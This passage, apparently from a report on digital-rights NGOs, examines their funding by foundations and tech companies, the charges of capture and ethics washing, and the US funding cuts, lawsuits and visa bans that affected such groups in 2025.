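Digital rights groups receive money from very different companies. CDT lists Google and Meta among the supporters that gave at least $500,000. The largest single payment to EDRi in 2025, €250,000, came from Vodafone Germany, a telephone company with its own interest in EU internet law. Mozilla and the search engine DuckDuckGo, which compete with Google, gave EDRi a combined €152,000. EFF's *2025 Annual Report* names four foundations and four companies but gives no amounts.

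Some groups refuse particular donors. Bits of Freedom takes no money from governments or the largest technology companies, according to its *Annual report 2025*. Access Now accepts money from both. The grants it lists for January 2026 include $125,000 from the Ford Foundation and $40,000 from Meta for its security helpline, and $50,000 from Netflix for its RightsCon conference.

These organisations are small. EDRi spent €2.4 million in 2025 and had 20 staff at the end of the year. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than €35 million that year on influencing EU technology rules, according to *Innovation or irrelevance* by SOMO, a Dutch NGO that investigates multinational companies. That is more than 14 times EDRi's total spending.

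Several foundations also pool their money and let a specialist body choose who gets it. One such pool, the European AI & Society Fund, gave €3.5 million in new grants to 45 organisations and 14 individual fellows in 2024, according to its *Our impact in 2024*. It announced the next commitment in *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI*. The Digital Freedom Fund does the same for lawsuits. In one recent round it financed 11 of 59 applications, with an average litigation grant of €38,000 (fundsforNGOs, 2025). The next call drew 73 applications.

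Such a grant covers only a fraction of a big case. The lawyers who challenged Idaho's disability formula donated time worth about $400,000 at a notional rate, roughly ten times the size of such a grant. So the Fund's lawyers and donors help decide which algorithms courts examine, much as the theory of patrons predicts.

### Whether NGOs speak for their funders

Critics say such organisations speak for the foundations that pay them rather than for the public. Some NGO staff partly agree. At the Paris workshop, an employee of a well-connected free-speech NGO said that "we can't pretend that we're totally independent in what drives our own priorities", and most of the others nodded. The same person said colleagues had stopped engaging with platforms partly because they had no impact to report to funders, and thought funders might next want work on generative AI.

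Funders also influence whom NGOs work with. Interviewees told Correia de Carvalho and Griffin that foundations expect their grantees to join coalitions, and a workshop participant complained that one funder had paid for two coalitions with opposing positions. This makes a single hidden agenda unlikely and suggests that funders follow fashionable subjects without keeping track of what they fund. Their choices still affect the public record, because a burst of reports on one issue may reflect a change in grant-making rather than in the problem.

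Membership is a partial answer. Bits of Freedom has 3,591 regular donors, who can stop paying if they dislike its work. But they make up about one in 5,000 Dutch people and are unlikely to be typical of the population. Income from individuals is growing more slowly than foundation money, and Bits of Freedom expects the individual share to fall to about 20% in 2026. It credits its lawsuit against Meta with attracting some of its new donors. Popular support can therefore distort priorities too, by rewarding cases against famous companies more than cases against an obscure benefits office.

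Foundations can also correct some of the inequality that the interviews describe. Social and environmental justice organisations make up more than half of the groups that the European AI & Society Fund supports, according to its *Annual report 2025*. EDRi raised the amount it passes on to its members and partners from €85,300 in 2024 to more than €200,000 in 2025, some of it simply to keep small groups running.

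The charge matters more for some claims than for others. Anyone can check a finding that a program rejects people who qualify for a discount, as Civio showed in Spain, whoever paid for the work. But an NGO's funding and membership matter a great deal when it tells a regulator that "the public" wants more or less moderation, because it has no election result to support that claim.

### Capture and ethics washing

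A watchdog is captured when money, jobs or friendly access lead it to serve the industry it watches. A company engages in "ethics washing" when it uses ethics codes, advisory boards or partnerships with NGOs to look responsible and delay binding rules. NGOs that take part may lend credibility to promises nobody enforces.

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who made the second charge, sat on the expert group that wrote the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines for AI. That April he complained publicly that only four of its 52 members were ethicists. He had helped draft "red lines" against uses such as lethal autonomous weapons, but the final text dropped them. He still thought the guidelines were the best available anywhere. The guidelines later fed into the EU AI Act, so they did not prevent regulation.

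The Partnership on AI, which the largest American technology companies founded in 2016, is a stronger case. Access Now joined it and then resigned in October 2020, saying it had not found that the Partnership changed member companies' attitudes. Its departure also counts against the charge, because an NGO that can leave and explain why still has some leverage, although the companies had already benefited from its membership.

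Platforms can use an NGO's credibility without funding the NGO, as two of the five people whom Siapera and Farries interviewed described. YouTube had used a civil society letter to suggest that it and the signatories were on the same side, and one signatory told the company never to do so again. Another organisation had asked a large platform to stop claiming that they shared the same arguments. The organisation and the platform both thought the law should limit platforms' liability, but for different reasons.

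Four of the five organisations refused to take platform money. The fifth had not decided, and its representative wondered about accepting perhaps 10% of its income from industry on condition that donors had no say over policy. In *Our funding, transparency, and a pathway to sustainability*, Access Now defends its acceptance of company money, insisting on "total independence" from the donors and explaining that a significant part of their money goes to events. The European AI & Society Fund's *Who's funding AI & Society work in Europe* argues for foundation funding, which it says leaves NGOs free of corporate interests. This is a funder's view of its own usefulness, but it fits the four organisations' refusals.

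CDT is the obvious organisation to test, since it takes the most company money of the three in the table and its European arm convenes the DSA coalition. Its 2020 positions on trusted flaggers and platform liability suited Google and Meta. But the Manila Principles had asked for even more protection from liability, and CDT also criticised New York's hiring law as too weak, which did not suit companies that sell or use hiring software. Its record doesn't show that donors bought its opinions. Company money could still affect the debate without changing anybody's mind, by helping groups that already agree with companies grow larger than groups that don't. A better test would compare an NGO's positions before and after a large donation, using its old consultation responses.

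### What company ethics staff say about outside pressure

NGOs sometimes have allies among a company's own staff. In a 2021 study, Bogdana Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 people who worked on responsible AI. Many described their companies as reactive, with managers acting when the press or a regulator pushed them. In 2023 Sanna Ali, Angèle Christin and colleagues published interviews with 25 technology workers whose job was to bring ethics into products. These workers struggled to get attention in companies organised around product launches. They could seldom express an ethical problem in the figures that managers used to set targets, and they lost contacts in each reorganisation. Raising a concern could also damage their careers.

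An audit like Gender Shades gives these employees some of what they lack, namely a number that a manager can track and a publication date that works like a launch deadline. A complaint that a company's whole business model is harmful provides neither, even if it is right. Outside pressure probably helps most when somebody inside the company already wants the change and the demand is narrow enough for one team to meet.

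Some NGO staff at the Paris workshop had sympathetic contacts in platforms' "trust and safety" teams, which handle moderation and abuse, but found that these people were too junior to act or could not see the relevant information. Most large platforms have cut such teams in recent years, leaving NGOs with fewer allies. All these accounts come from people with a reason to present themselves as well-meaning and overruled, but employees and campaigners agree about where the obstacle lies despite their different interests.

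### Cuts, lawsuits and visa bans

The Trump administration froze most American foreign aid in January 2025. In a survey of civil society groups in more than 50 countries, 67% said the freeze had hit them directly, according to Hivos' *US funding freeze triggers global crisis in human rights and democracy*. Of those, 40%, or about 27% of all respondents, were losing between a quarter and a half of their budgets. The survey covered health and democracy groups as well as digital rights groups, and groups in trouble may have been more likely to reply.

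European governments cut funding too. In Digital Freedom Fund's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), its directors name the Dutch government alongside the American one. Tech Policy Press' *How civil society is fighting to protect digital rights amid global crisis* reports a warning from a representative of a southern African media freedom group that the remaining support for its work could collapse. EDRi, which depends on foundations, ended 2025 with a small surplus and reserves for about four months. But about a fifth of its income came from the Ford and MacArthur foundations and two Open Society bodies, all American. In September 2025 the *New York Times* reported that a senior Justice Department official had told prosecutors to plan investigations of the Open Society Foundations, which called the accusations politically motivated. European digital rights groups are therefore exposed to American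 politics even if they take no government money.

Besides blocking audits, platforms have sued their critics. In July 2023, X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which had reported on hate speech on the platform. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024, concluding that X wanted to punish the group for its speech, and X appealed. X also sued Media Matters, an American media watchdog, over a report that big brands' ads had appeared beside pro-Nazi posts. By July 2025 Media Matters had run up about $15 million in legal fees, according to the *New York Times*. That is roughly five times EDRi's annual income, so a lawsuit on this scale could close most digital rights groups before a judge ruled.

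US officials then opened investigations of their own. In May 2025 the Federal Trade Commission began investigating whether Media Matters had colluded with advertisers to boycott platforms. In August a judge blocked the agency's demand for documents, finding that it was probably retaliation. In 2021 an official of the same agency had defended NYU's researchers against Facebook. In July 2025 the Republican majority on the House Judiciary Committee published a report describing the DSA as a foreign threat to American free speech.

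On 23 December 2025 the State Department announced visa bans on five Europeans. One was Thierry Breton, the former EU commissioner who had overseen the DSA. The others lead groups that work against online hate and disinformation: Imran Ahmed of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index, and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg and Josephine Ballon of HateAid, a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse. The Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, said they had organised efforts to coerce American platforms into censoring Americans.

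HateAid's leaders called the ban an act of repression by a government trying to silence its critics. The Global Disinformation Index said the ban was itself government censorship. Ahmed, a British citizen with permanent residence in the United States, went to court, and on 25 December a judge temporarily barred the government from detaining him.

The government's accusation has some basis. In 2021 the Center for Countering Digital Hate named twelve people, several of them American, as the source of most anti-vaccine content on social media, and urged platforms to remove them. HateAid is a trusted flagger under the DSA, so its reports get priority. Platforms also tend to apply one set of rules everywhere, so pressure in Europe can affect what Americans see. But neither group can remove a post. Urging a company to do so is a form of speech, and the company can refuse.

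The accusation is stronger against Breton, who held public power. Some digital rights groups had made a related complaint about him in August 2024, when Access Now and others asked him in an open letter to stop politicising the DSA, as Correia de Carvalho and Griffin note. Some NGOs in this field have opposed European officials who wanted more content removed.

The pressure in Europe is mostly quieter. The *Civic space update* from the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA) describes how short deadlines limit what NGOs can contribute to complex laws. A Council of Europe study of 2024 and 2025 warns that NGOs are losing their capacity to influence policy with evidence.

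It is uncertain how much all this has changed NGOs' work. The Paris workshop took place eight months before the visa bans. By then, at least one organisation had moved resources from lobbying platforms to confrontational methods such as litigation, while an academic interviewed that May said nothing had changed in their research. Later interviews may understate the damage, because the organisations easiest for researchers to reach are those still open and willing to talk.
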